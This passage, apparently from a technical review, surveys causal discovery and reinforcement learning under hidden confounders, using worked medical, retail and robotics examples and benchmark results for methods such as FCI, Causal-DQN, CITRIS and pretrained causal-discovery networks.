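The damage was greater when the learner ignored a variable it had. In another scenario, customers compared each price with the previous one, and the staff allowed for this. A learner that left the previous price out of its state earned 9% to 15% less than the staff, while one that included it earned 10% to 62% more.

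Controlling for every recorded variable can also bias the estimate. In another example, port congestion raises prices and reduces shipping capacity, while a strong market increases both capacity and bookings. Nobody records congestion or market strength. Capacity is then a collider: among weeks with the same capacity, a congested port suggests a strong market, so high prices tend to accompany high bookings. This makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Andersen and Zhao show that the correct analysis leaves capacity out. The tests in CDL and FOCUS would include capacity, because they hold every other present variable fixed.

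### A doctor who sees more than the chart

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts. Half of them have a grey complexion, a sign of serious illness that the doctor notices but never writes down. The doctor treats 80% of the patients with a grey complexion and 20% of the rest. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups.

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
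|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey complexion | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Normal complexion | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| **All, as charted** | **500** | **210 (42%)** | **500** | **340 (68%)** |

The charts show only the bottom row, where treatment seems to lower the chance of recovery by 26 points. But 60% would recover if the doctor treated everyone and 50% if the doctor treated no one, so treatment actually raises the chance of recovery by 10 points.

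Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the two formulas behind these figures, where s is the recorded state, a the action, R the outcome and u the hidden variable:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

Both calculations use the same recovery rates, 30% for grey patients and 90% for the others, but weight them differently. Among treated patients, 80% are grey, which gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%. Among all patients, 50% are grey, which gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%.

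Hidden information can make the learned graph wrong as well as the effect estimates. Time order rules out an arrow from recovery back to treatment, so a discovery algorithm that assumes no hidden confounders explains the correlation with an arrow from treatment to recovery. In this example the drug does affect recovery, but the algorithm gets the sign wrong. If the drug did nothing, 32% of treated patients and 68% of untreated ones would recover, and the algorithm would draw a false arrow, with σ(γ) approaching 1 as the number of charts grows. The algorithm can also miss a real arrow. If the drug helps by 10 points and the doctor treats 7 in 12 of the grey patients and 5 in 12 of the others, 55% of both treated and untreated patients recover, so there is no correlation to detect.

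Recording a hidden variable does not always make the data sufficient to judge each action. In Bareinboim and colleagues' clinic example, the hidden variable is age, scaled from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one choice of the example's parameters, patients recover if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.2 under treatment 1. None of the patients who received treatment 0 recovered, compared with 25% of those who received treatment 1, yet if everyone received the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and only 20% under treatment 1. Adding age to the records would remove the confounding, but the records would still not show how well treatment 0 works for younger patients, because none of them received it.

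### The confounded Markov decision process

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a confounded Markov decision process with the same three equations as da Costa Cunha and colleagues' model, for the action, the reward and the next state. The equations share a hidden variable U(t), which graphs usually show as two double-headed arrows, one between the action and the reward and one between the action and the next state. U(t) is drawn afresh at every step, so the recordings still satisfy the Markov property.

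Bareinboim and colleagues show the consequences with their shop example, where the stock, the manager's decision and the day's profit are each 0 or 1. On a normal day, reordering is profitable only if the shop is empty. On 90% of days, an unrecorded disruption reverses this, and reordering is profitable only if the shop is full. The manager's decision also depends on the disruption and is always wrong. The manager reorders when the shop is full on normal days and when it is empty on disrupted days. The shop makes a profit only when an independent price fluctuation turns a loss into a gain, which happens on 10% of days.

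In the records, the chance of profit is therefore 10% for every combination of stock and decision. An independence test would delete the arrow from the decision to the profit, and a planner would then rate all policies as equally good. But reordering only when the shop is full yields a profit on 82% of days, while the seemingly more sensible policy of reordering only when it is empty yields a profit on 18%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is worth 8.2 and the manager's is worth 1.

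Replacing the profit equation with one in which profit depends only on the price fluctuation leaves the probability of every recorded trajectory unchanged. In a shop with this new equation, no policy does better than the manager's. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any process with this causal diagram, there is another that has the same recorded transitions and rewards but responds differently to interventions. Finding the best policy therefore requires an experiment or an assumption about the hidden variable.

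### Graphs that admit doubt

Some of the responses to this problem return a graph, and others return only the value of a policy or a policy to follow. The best-known method that returns a graph is FCI (fast causal inference), which *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews. Like PC, it removes links by testing conditional independence, but it allows for hidden confounders and for records that include only a selected group of cases. It then marks both ends of each remaining link:

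- An arrowhead means that the variable at that end does not cause the other.
- A tail means that the variable at that end does cause the other, perhaps through further variables.
- A circle means that the tests leave the matter open.

A link with two arrowheads therefore indicates a hidden common cause. In the car example, the wipers and brakes both respond to unrecorded rain. Suppose the recordings also include a faulty switch that sometimes starts the wipers, and traffic lights that sometimes make the driver brake. The fault is unrelated to braking overall, but the two are related among moments when the wipers are on, because a fault makes rain a less likely explanation for the wipers. This makes the wipers a collider, so FCI puts an arrowhead at their end of the link between wipers and brakes. The same reasoning with the traffic lights puts an arrowhead at the braking end, and the two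 arrowheads together mean that neither causes the other.

In the doctor example, the charts alone give only a circle at the treatment end and an arrowhead at the recovery end, meaning that treatment may cause recovery, a hidden variable may cause both, or both. A variable that directly affects only the doctor's decision can help, such as a record of who was on duty, if some doctors are readier to treat than others. If treatment were unconfounded, knowing the doctor would not help predict recovery once the treatment was known, and FCI could replace the circle with a tail. With the hidden sign, knowing the doctor does help. If eager doctors treat every grey patient and 40% of the others, while reluctant ones treat 60% of grey patients and none of the others, 47% of the eager doctors' treated patients recover, against 30% of the reluctant doctors', so FCI correctly keeps the circle.

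FCI still relies on faithfulness, so it would delete the shopkeeper's arrow to profit just as PC would. Versions for time series, such as tsFCI, apply the same tests to a window of successive steps, rule out causes that come after their effects, and give the same marks to links that repeat from step to step. RFCI performs fewer tests but produces a less informative graph. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024), a survey, describes the variant GFCI. It first scores whole graphs to find a broad set of links, then uses FCI to prune and orient them.

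### Proxies for the hidden variable

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. Suppose a nurse notes "looks unwell" for 80% of grey patients and 20% of the others, whatever their treatment or outcome. Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same note shrinks the apparent effect only from −26 points to about −16, because the note is often wrong.

If the nurse's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Of the 500 treated patients, 340 have the note. If g of them are grey, then 0.8g + 0.2(500 − g) = 340, so g = 400. Of the 210 treated patients who recovered, 114 have the note, so the same calculation gives 120 grey patients. The recovery rate for treated grey patients is 120/400 = 30%, and repeating this for each group gives the true effect of +10 points. The calculation divides by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the nurse wrote the note equally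 often for both kinds of patient, the divisor would be zero and the method would fail.

Error rates are seldom known, so *proximal* methods use two proxies instead. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses the previous and present observations as the two proxies. For each action, it arranges the probabilities of one observation given the other in a matrix. Inverting these matrices replaces the division by 0.6 and gives the expected reward of a policy that uses only recorded variables.

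Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method needs a hidden variable that persists over time, such as a patient's frailty. They note that their assumptions fail if the variable is redrawn at every step, which is how Li and colleagues define the confounded process. Neither method's theory therefore covers the other's setting.

The test simulated a nine-hour stay in intensive care, with four recorded levels of severity, three intensities of treatment and a hidden risk that was low or high. Across 1,000 simulated patients, the policy learned with the correction earned about 1.4% more than one learned by plain averaging. The corrected model also predicted the patients' condition better from the second hour on. The theorem does not strictly apply to this simulation, because one of the matrices it requires to be invertible is not square. That matrix has eight rows, one for each combination of severity and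 risk, but only four columns, one for each severity.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a much larger gain, 65% on average, in three simulated one-step tasks: choosing a drug dose, a price and an advertising bid. Their policy received a proxy within about 0.1 of the hidden variable, which ranged from 0 to 1, and learned to imitate the logged actions. The rival policy received no proxy, so the comparison mainly shows that information about the hidden variable is useful and gives little evidence of how well the method corrects for confounding.

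None of these experiments produced a graph, but *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* describes proxy methods that test whether an arrow exists between two variables despite a hidden common cause. One of them, for time series, relies on each variable causing its own next value, so neighbouring values can serve as proxies.

### Bounds in place of estimates

Another response is to calculate the range in which the unknown effect must lie. In the doctor's charts, 21% of all patients received treatment and recovered. The half who went untreated might all have recovered with treatment, or none of them might have. Between 21% and 71% of patients would therefore recover if everyone were treated, and between 34% and 84% if no one were. The effect of treatment lies between −63 and +37 percentage points. For two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes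 zero, so without further assumptions it can never establish that an arrow exists.

Li and colleagues extend the lower bound to sequences of decisions. Their lower bound for the value of action x in state s is the sum of two parts:

- P(x | s) × (the average recorded reward after x + γ × the average bound for the next state)
- P(other actions | s) × (the lowest possible reward + γ × the bound for the worst possible next state)

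Here γ is the discount factor. The agent takes the action with the highest bound, and the true value of the best policy is never lower than that bound.

An agent that chooses the action with the highest guaranteed recovery rate can choose the worse action. The lower bound on recovery is 0.5 × 42% = 21% for treating and 0.5 × 68% = 34% for not treating, so the cautious agent withholds a treatment that works. The 34% bound is correct, since 50% would recover without treatment, but 60% would have recovered if everyone had been treated.

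They built the rule into a neural network, Causal-DQN, and tested it on 12 Atari games. A skilled demonstrator saw the whole screen and chose the moves, while the learner saw a screen with parts masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator tends to aim for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. Three versions of DQN served as baselines. Two learned from the same demonstrations, one of them with a memory, and the third played the masked game itself. These are average scores over five runs of a million steps:

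| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, same demonstrations | DQN, own play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 288.8 | 7,327.2 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 2,316.8 | 881.8 | 1,191.6 | 1,747.6 |
| **Mean of all 12 games, demonstrator = 1** | **1.00** | **0.10** | **0.13** | **1.04** |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. Its lead over the baselines is very large, but confounding may not explain all of it. Standard DQN tends to overrate actions that the demonstrator seldom took, even when nothing is hidden, and the worst-case rule corrects that as well. Li and colleagues did not include a baseline that corrects only for this overrating. They also report that DQN starts to improve after about three million steps when it plays the masked games itself. The masks mostly covered things a player can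 do without, such as the score, so a good policy existed that did not need the hidden information. The theory also assumes that the hidden variable is drawn independently at each step, but an opponent's paddle stays close to its previous position.

### Combining recordings with experiments

Even a small experiment can reveal a hidden confounder. If 42% of treated patients recover in the charts but 60% do when a coin toss decides who gets treatment, something unrecorded must have influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. With enough charts to know the 42% precisely, about 120 randomly treated patients put this difference four standard errors from zero. Measuring the treatment's effect to the same standard takes far more patients, about 780 in each arm if the trial is the only source of data.

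*Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) presents an algorithm that learns a graph in a causal bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an intervention and collects a payoff. The algorithm first intervenes to find which recorded variables cause which. It then looks for hidden confounders between pairs of variables by checking whether one variable behaves differently when the other is set to a value than when it is observed at that value. Earlier tests of this kind worked only for directly linked pairs, but this one works for any pair.

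*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) adapts FCI to interventional data with hidden confounders and records that leave out some cases after treatment, as when a hospital keeps files only on patients who return. In simulations with two or three hidden confounders and two or three such selection effects, the method, F-FCI, identified true causal links where rival methods reported false ones.

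Recordings can also improve an experiment. The charts show that treating everyone would cure at most 71% of patients, so if 16 of 20 patients in a small trial recover, that 80% must be partly luck. Experiments cannot replace recordings, because interventional data cannot determine what another agent's recordings will look like, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove.

The comparison requires the recordings and the experiment to describe the same population. Suppose the doctor had always chosen treatments by coin toss, so that nothing was confounded and the charts correctly showed that 60% of treated patients recover. In a trial at a hospital where only 30% of patients are grey, 72% of treated patients would recover, and comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest a hidden confounder.

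## Choosing variables and time steps, and edges that exist only in some states

Every method described so far starts from a table with a column for each variable and a row for each moment, and most look for a single graph that holds in every row. Someone has to choose the columns and the interval between rows, and the graph may change from one row to the next.

### Which variables

Instead of the car's distance x and dashboard reading w, one could record their sum, p = x + w, and their difference, m = x − w. The information is the same, and the car's equations become

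p(t+1) = 0.95p(t) + 0.45m(t) + 0.5a(t) + noise

m(t+1) = −0.05p(t) + 0.45m(t) + 0.5a(t) + noise

The graph for x and w has four arrows into the next state, and the graph for p and m has all six possible arrows. If the original noise terms are Gaussian with equal variances, the new ones are independent as well, so both descriptions meet the assumptions of the one-test theorem and predict equally well. A preference for fewer arrows favours x and w. Interventions do too, because tampering with the dial changes only w in the first description but both p and m in the second.

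Redundant columns cause a different problem. Suppose a robot has a one-metre arm with one joint, and the state includes the joint's angle and the hand's height. Each determines the other, so the tests delete real arrows, as they did for the car with two position sensors. The next angle and the next height also depend on each other within the same step. If the motor sometimes slips, so that the next angle is equally likely to be 10° or 20°, the hand will be at 17 cm or 34 cm. A model that predicts the two separately will put the hand at the wrong height for its angle half the time, and a planner would plan from these impossible states. One can drop either column and calculate it from the other, but with several joints the choice affects how many arrows the graph has.

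A long list of variables may need to be shortened before causal discovery can start. The standard research interface to the game StarCraft II provides hundreds of variables. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, found this too many for causal discovery and kept six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, plus money and time.

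The list must also include enough past values. A single video frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so Atari-playing agents usually receive the last four frames. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) shows how to choose the smallest sufficient set of past and present values when the causal graph is known. The set must contain every variable that directly affects the reward, and everything that directly affects the variables chosen for the next step. In the paper's experiments, deep learning agents that received only this minimal state often did no better than agents with ordinary inputs, and sometimes did worse. Agents did better when they could also select from the rest of the history.

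This is circular, because CDL and FOCUS need a sufficient state before they can find the graph. PCMCI avoids the circularity by searching over past values, provided that the recordings include everything relevant.

### Learning the variables from images

When the recordings are videos, the columns are pixels, and no single pixel causes much. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables as well as the graph, which can be impossible without further information. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ball moving in two dimensions. If its horizontal and vertical positions follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance, any other pair of perpendicular axes describes the ball equally well, just as p and m could replace x and w.

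CITRIS uses interventions to learn causal variables from sequences of images. At each step, the learner receives the image and a list of which variables someone intervened on, but not the values they were set to. The method assumes that each image determines the causal variables, that the rules stay the same over time, and that no variable affects another within a step.

A neural network encodes each image as a list of numbers, and the method learns to assign each number to one causal variable or to a leftover group. It predicts each variable's numbers from the previous image and a flag for whether anyone intervened on that variable. If a group mixed the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, predicting it well would take the flags for both, but the method uses only one per group. This pushes the network to encode the two positions separately.

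Two variables may remain inseparable if people always intervene on both together or never intervene on either. Recordings of a purposeful agent could easily have this problem, for example if a driver always brakes and steers at the same time. CITRIS also recovers only the part of a variable that interventions change. Suppose a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same place in the other box. CITRIS identifies which box the ball is in but puts its position within the box in the leftover group.

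Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on rendered videos of objects whose position, rotation, colour and lighting influenced one another. At each step, every variable had a 10% chance of an intervention that overrode its usual causes. The scores below are R², the share of a true variable's variation that the matching numbers predict, averaged over the variables:

| Method | Teapots only | Seven shapes |
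|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE (assumes the variables are independent) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| iVAE, adapted (has the flags but does not assign them to groups) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CITRIS, trained from scratch | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| CITRIS, on top of a pretrained image encoder | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Its successors relax some of the requirements. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), iCITRIS allows effects within a time step, such as a switch that lights a bulb at once, if the interventions override all of a variable's usual causes and the learner is given their targets. In *BISCUIT*, Lippe et al. (2023) remove the need for known targets. They assume that each variable has two mechanisms, such as one when a robot touches an object and one when it does not, and they learn which mechanism applies. BISCUIT needs at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 different actions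 for n variables, or five for eight variables.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, also start from recorded actions. They study networks that encode each observation as a list of numbers and learn to predict the next list from the current one and the action. They prove that the numbers match the true variables one to one, up to order and rescaling, if the observations determine the state and at least 2d + 1 actions change the mechanisms of the d variables in sufficiently different ways. With Gaussian noise, the second condition requires the actions to change how noisy each variable is as well as its average, so the car's steering, which only shifts the average, does not meet it. Recordings of an agent that always does the same thing in the same state also fail the condition, because they contain only one action per state.

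In simulations, the average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. The correlation fell when actions changed only the average or only the noise. Recovering the graph was harder. Even with a correlation of about 0.96, the F1 score for arrows was only about 0.70, mostly because the method missed real arrows.

Good predictions are not enough to show that a method has found the true variables. In one of the simulated visual tasks, a decoder could reconstruct the state from a rival method's representation almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.989, but the representation's individual numbers had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the true variables. Similarly, p and m together determine x and w exactly, but neither is x or w.

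All these successes come from simulations, most of them built to satisfy the assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three existing methods on a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The researchers controlled the causal variables, which were the three colour settings and the two filter angles. CITRIS had an R² of 0.092 on the real images and 0.120 on simulated ones. A method that compares data from different interventions had a correlation of 0.891 on the simulated images but only 0.285 on the real ones, probably because of camera noise and flicker. The third method recovered the colours but not the angles.

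The images do contain the information, because an ordinary network trained on the right answers could read all five settings from them. But the test may somewhat understate CITRIS's performance. Gamella and colleagues used only the version trained from scratch and left out a step from the original experiments, which used the true variables to choose between trained models. Someone with real recordings would not have the true variables either, so the original published scores may be optimistic for practical use.

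### How long a step should be

Suppose that a dimmer A controls a lamp B, that a light meter C measures the lamp, and that each effect takes one step:

A(t+1) = 0.8A(t) + e_A(t+1)

B(t+1) = A(t) + e_B(t+1)

C(t+1) = B(t) + e_C(t+1)

The noise terms are independent, with variance 1. If the recording contains only every second step, substitution gives the equations that a learner will find:

A(t+2) = 0.64A(t) + 0.8e_A(t+1) + e_A(t+2)

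B(t+2) = 0.8A(t) + e_A(t+1) + e_B(t+2)

C(t+2) = A(t) + e_B(t+1) + e_C(t+2)

The learned graph no longer has an arrow from the lamp to the meter, and instead has a direct arrow from the dimmer to the meter. It correctly predicts the effect of a brief change at a recorded moment, but it is wrong about lasting changes. If someone unplugs the lamp, the meter stops responding to the dimmer, but the graph implies that it will keep responding.

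The unrecorded step also creates a hidden common cause. The noise e_A(t+1) affects both A(t+2) and B(t+2), so they have a correlation of 0.44 even when the values recorded at time t are held fixed. A learner that allows same-step arrows will probably draw one between the dimmer and the lamp.

In a linear system with one-step coefficient matrix M, recording every k-th step gives the matrix Mᵏ. This matrix has an arrow wherever a route of exactly k true arrows connects two variables, unless several routes cancel. It may be impossible to recover M from Mᵏ. With k = 2, M and −M give the same M², and with Gaussian noise they give the same distribution for the recorded series. In the lamp example, −M describes a dimmer that darkens the lamp when turned up and a meter whose reading falls as the lamp gets brighter. Mingming Gong and colleagues proved in 2015 that non-Gaussian noise can make the one-step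 equations identifiable from data recorded this way, under fairly mild conditions.

Averaging over several steps, as monthly statistics do, causes a related problem. If each row averages two steps of the lamp system, the dimmer's setting in the first step affects the lamp's light in the second, so a one-step effect appears partly as an effect within the same row. For the car, distance and steering then affect each other within a single row, and a graph without cycles cannot represent that loop.

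Zhu and colleagues ran into the time-step problem when they tested FOCUS on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each recorded step covers many simulation steps with the action held constant, during which nearly every variable comes to affect nearly every other. Suppose a robot has six joints in a row, each of which directly affects only itself and its neighbours. After one simulation step the causal graph has 16 of 36 possible arrows, after two it has 24, and after five it has all 36. Once the correct graph is full, FOCUS becomes the same as MOPO. They therefore report MuJoCo results only for the inverted pendulum, whose graph stays sparse.

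Recording more often restores the missing steps but makes each arrow weaker. If the car's recorder recorded twenty times as often, the steering coefficient per step would fall from 0.5 to 0.025 and the noise variance from 1 to 0.05. If the driver's unsteadiness kept the same variance at each shorter step, the conditional mutual information (CMI) for the steering arrow would fall from 0.11 to 0.006. Having twenty times as many transitions makes up for this in a significance test, but a fixed CMI threshold of 0.01 would delete the arrow, so the threshold has to change with the time step.

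### Arrows that come and go

A robot arm affects a block only while touching it. One structural equation covers both cases:

next position of block = present position + push, if the arm is touching it

next position of block = present position, otherwise

A single graph for the whole recording needs an arrow from the arm to the block, because the arm sometimes affects it. A local causal graph describes only part of the state space and leaves out arrows from variables that make no difference there. In states without contact, the local graph has no arrow from the arm to the block. This graph holds only for interventions that keep the arm and block apart, since moving the arm far enough would bring it into contact.

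Rare contact also makes the arrow hard to find. CMI averages over all recorded states. If knowing the push improves the log-probability of the block's next position by 0.5 during contact, and the arm touches the block in 1% of transitions, the average is 0.005, below a threshold of 0.01. This may be why CDL missed so many arrows in its robot task.

In an action-influence model, the graph depends on the action. Each variable has a separate structural equation for every action, so a model with 5 actions and 6 variables has 30 equations. In earlier versions, experts drew the graphs. One could instead learn them by splitting the recordings by action and running discovery on each part, but this leaves little data for rare actions and is impossible if actions are continuous.

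Yu and colleagues instead use all the data to find one graph, with the same kind of test as CDL and FOCUS, and then work out which arrows matter for each action. A network converts the action into a vector q and learns a fixed vector k_i for each state variable i. The weight of variable i is

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_j exp(k_j · q))

where the sum covers the direct causes in the overall graph. For a given action, the method keeps the causes whose weight exceeds a threshold.

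In a small environment they designed to contain misleading correlations, it recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for separate discovery for each action and 90.0% for the weights alone, without the first graph. In StarCraft, the weights alone led to explanations such as supply depots growing in number simply because time passes.

The vectors k_i do not depend on the state, so the same action always gives the same graph. In the robot example, "push" would wrongly give the same graph whether or not the gripper was touching the block. The learned graph for StarCraft also has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers earn that money by collecting minerals. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's policy, which explored too little of what happens when it builds more workers.

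*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) builds a new graph at every moment. In a game of billiards, any ball can hit any other, so a fixed graph has to connect them all, even though most balls are not touching at any given time. The model represents objects and forces separately. One controller selects the pair of objects that produce a force, another selects which of the two it affects, and both are trained by reinforcement learning. The model predicted simulated physical interactions better than models that connect everything, especially over longer periods and when the number of objects varied. This is weaker evidence that the graphs are correct than Yu and colleagues' direct comparison with true dependencies, because Ghosh and colleagues found that models can predict well with the wrong graph.

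### When the link itself is hidden

Contact between the arm and the block is visible in their positions, but in other systems something unrecorded determines whether a link exists. In *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models*, Orujlu and colleagues treat the links as variables with causes of their own. A nerve cell's type, for example, affects both which cells it connects to and how it responds to them.

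If the data include neither the links nor their causes, the graph and the mechanisms become confounded. Suppose a block moves half the time when a robot pushes it. The gripper may make contact half the time and move the block whenever it does, or it may always make contact but fail to move the block half the time. Single pushes cannot distinguish these explanations, but two pushes in quick succession might. If contact lasts through both pushes, the block moves both times in 50% of cases under the first explanation, and in 25% under the second if the failures are independent.

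The structural parameter γ can't represent this difference. A value of σ(γ) = 0.5 means the learner is unsure whether a permanent arrow exists, whereas here the learner could be certain that the arrow exists half the time.

Orujlu and colleagues found this confounding in simulations of a retina and of a gene network when the links were hidden. Interventions aimed at particular pathways recovered how each pathway turned inputs into outputs. Setting a variable's value may not be enough to tell mechanisms apart, because it changes everything the variable affects at once. For example, a mechanism that calculates x(y + z) and one that calculates xy + xz agree for every setting of x, y and z. But with y = z = 1, changing x from 2 to 3 only where each mechanism first uses it gives 6 for the first and 5 for the second.

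An agent's ordinary actions seldom isolate a single link in this way. Another solution is to record the link directly, which the robot could do with a touch sensor in its gripper.

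## Models trained in advance to infer graphs, and the benchmark record

The discovery methods described so far rerun their tests or retrain their networks for each new set of recordings. In amortised discovery, researchers instead train a single network on recordings from thousands of systems, and the network can then produce a graph for a new recording in one pass.

### One mechanism, many graphs

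The approach grew out of work on simulated physics. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, studied moving objects that influence one another, such as particles with invisible springs between some pairs. The spring law is the same in every simulation, but the connected pairs differ. An encoder network takes the objects' trajectories and gives each pair a probability for each type of link, such as "spring" or "no spring". A decoder network then uses a graph sampled from those probabilities to predict how the objects will move. Both networks are trained together to reduce the prediction error, so the encoder learns to find links without being trained on true graphs.

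Training can fail if the decoder learns to predict without using the graph. Over a single step, a particle moves almost in a straight line whether or not a spring pulls on it, so the links hardly improve the prediction. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own output, and used a separate network for each type of link.

They trained on 50,000 simulations of each system. The table shows the percentage of links the encoder classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

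| System | 5 objects | 10 objects | 10 objects, encoder trained on true graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charged particles | 82.1 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Coupled oscillators | 96.0 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

The last column shows that the trajectories contain enough information to find nearly every link, so the lower scores come from learning without being given the true links. With five charged particles, the model misclassified nearly a fifth of the links, but its one-step predictions were almost as accurate as those of a model given the true graph. Distant particles barely affect each other, so those mistakes reduced accuracy only slightly.

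Kipf and colleagues also used 12,000 short recordings of professional basketball, each following the ball and four players through a "pick and roll", a play in which one attacker blocks a defender to free a teammate. Here the decoder models how players respond to one another, so it learns their policies. Their model predicted movement better than a recurrent network without a graph, but no better than a model that linked all the players and the ball to one another. One type of link mostly joined the ball and its handler to the other players, which is plausible, but nobody knows the true graph.

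Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Causal Discovery*, turned this model into a method for causal discovery. They assume that recording s follows

x_s(t+1) = g(x_s(1), …, x_s(t), G_s) + noise

where the mechanism g is the same for all recordings and the graph G_s can differ. This changes the roles of the two sets of parameters. Ke and colleagues store γ as a matrix that describes one system. Here the encoder computes a new γ for each recording, while a single θ, the decoder's weights, serves them all. The encoder's own weights amount to a procedure for getting from data to graphs.

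If only one driver in a set watched the dashboard, that would break DYNOTEARS's assumption of a single graph, but not this model's assumption. Drivers who steer with different strengths would break this model's assumption, unless it had separate link types for firm and gentle steering. The implementation also applies the same function to every linked pair, which suits neurons or particles better than a car, whose distance and steering are different kinds of quantity.

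Löwe and colleagues can also infer the graph without the encoder, by holding θ fixed and adjusting it until the decoder predicts the new recording as well as possible. This makes γ a set of trainable parameters again. The method worked better than the encoder when there were few training recordings.

On five coupled oscillators, their method's area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.952, while the best of six rivals, a linear Granger test, scored 0.647. But in simulated brain scans, all 50 recordings shared one graph, so the method could not benefit from training across different graphs. It scored 0.688 there, against 0.728 for mutual information, a simple measure of dependence. The method was also sensitive to measurement error. Adding noise a third as large as the variation in the data lowered its scores to about the level its rivals reached on clean data.

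### Learning from simulated answers

Most of the 2026 models are trained on time series whose causal graph is known. A simulator draws a random graph and random mechanisms and generates a series from them, and the network learns to output the graph. In *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 0.9 to 24 million parameters on 275,000 such series, averaging 500 steps each. About 230,000 came from randomly generated systems and 45,000 from models fitted to real measurements of energy, weather and transport. The networks accept up to 12 variables and output a probability for every possible arrow at lags of one to three steps.

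These are AUC scores for the largest network and for three methods that fit each dataset separately:

| Test data | Pretrained network | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | Time-series LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random systems like those in training | 0.865 | 0.800 | 0.605 | 0.861 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.984 | 0.768 | 0.483 | 0.781 |
| Ten coupled oscillators | 0.931 | 0.635 | 0.519 | 0.647 |
| Models fitted to climate data | 0.982 | 0.927 | 0.708 | 0.938 |

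The training data included no brain scans or oscillators, so those two rows are the strongest evidence that the network generalises. The climate row is weaker evidence because its graph describes a fitted model rather than the climate itself, and the network was trained on similar fitted models. The scores also appear to include each variable's arrow to its own next value. Löwe and colleagues left those arrows out of their scores because they are the easiest to predict.

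Variety in the training data mattered more than network size. Replacing a fifth of the random systems with fitted ones raised the AUC on brain scans from 0.874 to 0.960. On random systems, the network with 12 million parameters did better (0.909) than the one with 24 million.

Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, built a larger network, with 139 million parameters, for data without a time order. It also outputs a matrix of the probabilities that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause. On 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, it narrowly had the best average F1 of 19 methods (0.531 against 0.516). It made 0.875 errors per variable, compared with 0.956 for the runner-up. For a graph with one arrow per variable, a method that predicted no arrows would make one error per variable.

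*CausalMoE* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "billion-scale" model for Granger causality. The model turns each stretch of a time series into a written summary and a picture, and passes these to frozen language and vision-language models. The summary and picture are computed from the series, so they add no information about the system. Any benefit must come from what the frozen models learned from other data.

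Other pretrained networks estimate causal effects without outputting a graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) introduces networks that take a table of people's characteristics, treatments and outcomes, and estimate a treatment's effect. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) supplies training data for a version that handles time series. Its generator produced 100,000 systems of three to ten variables, each with one 50-step series without an intervention and another with one. After 11 minutes of training on these systems, a small network predicted the results of interventions in new systems about as accurately as linear models fitted to each system separately.

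### No agents in the training data

None of these simulators includes an agent with a goal. Some random systems will contain a variable that happens to counteract changes in another, but nothing tunes that effect to keep anything steady. Thumm and Chen's generator chooses the target, timing and size of each intervention before the simulation runs, so the interventions never respond to the system's state.

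The effect estimators come closest, because they allow the treatment to depend on the patient's recorded characteristics. But each patient gets a single decision, so there is no feedback. The models that Stith and colleagues describe also typically assume no hidden confounders, which excludes a doctor who acts on something unrecorded, such as a grey complexion. They also assume that every treatment is possible for every kind of patient, which excludes a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation.

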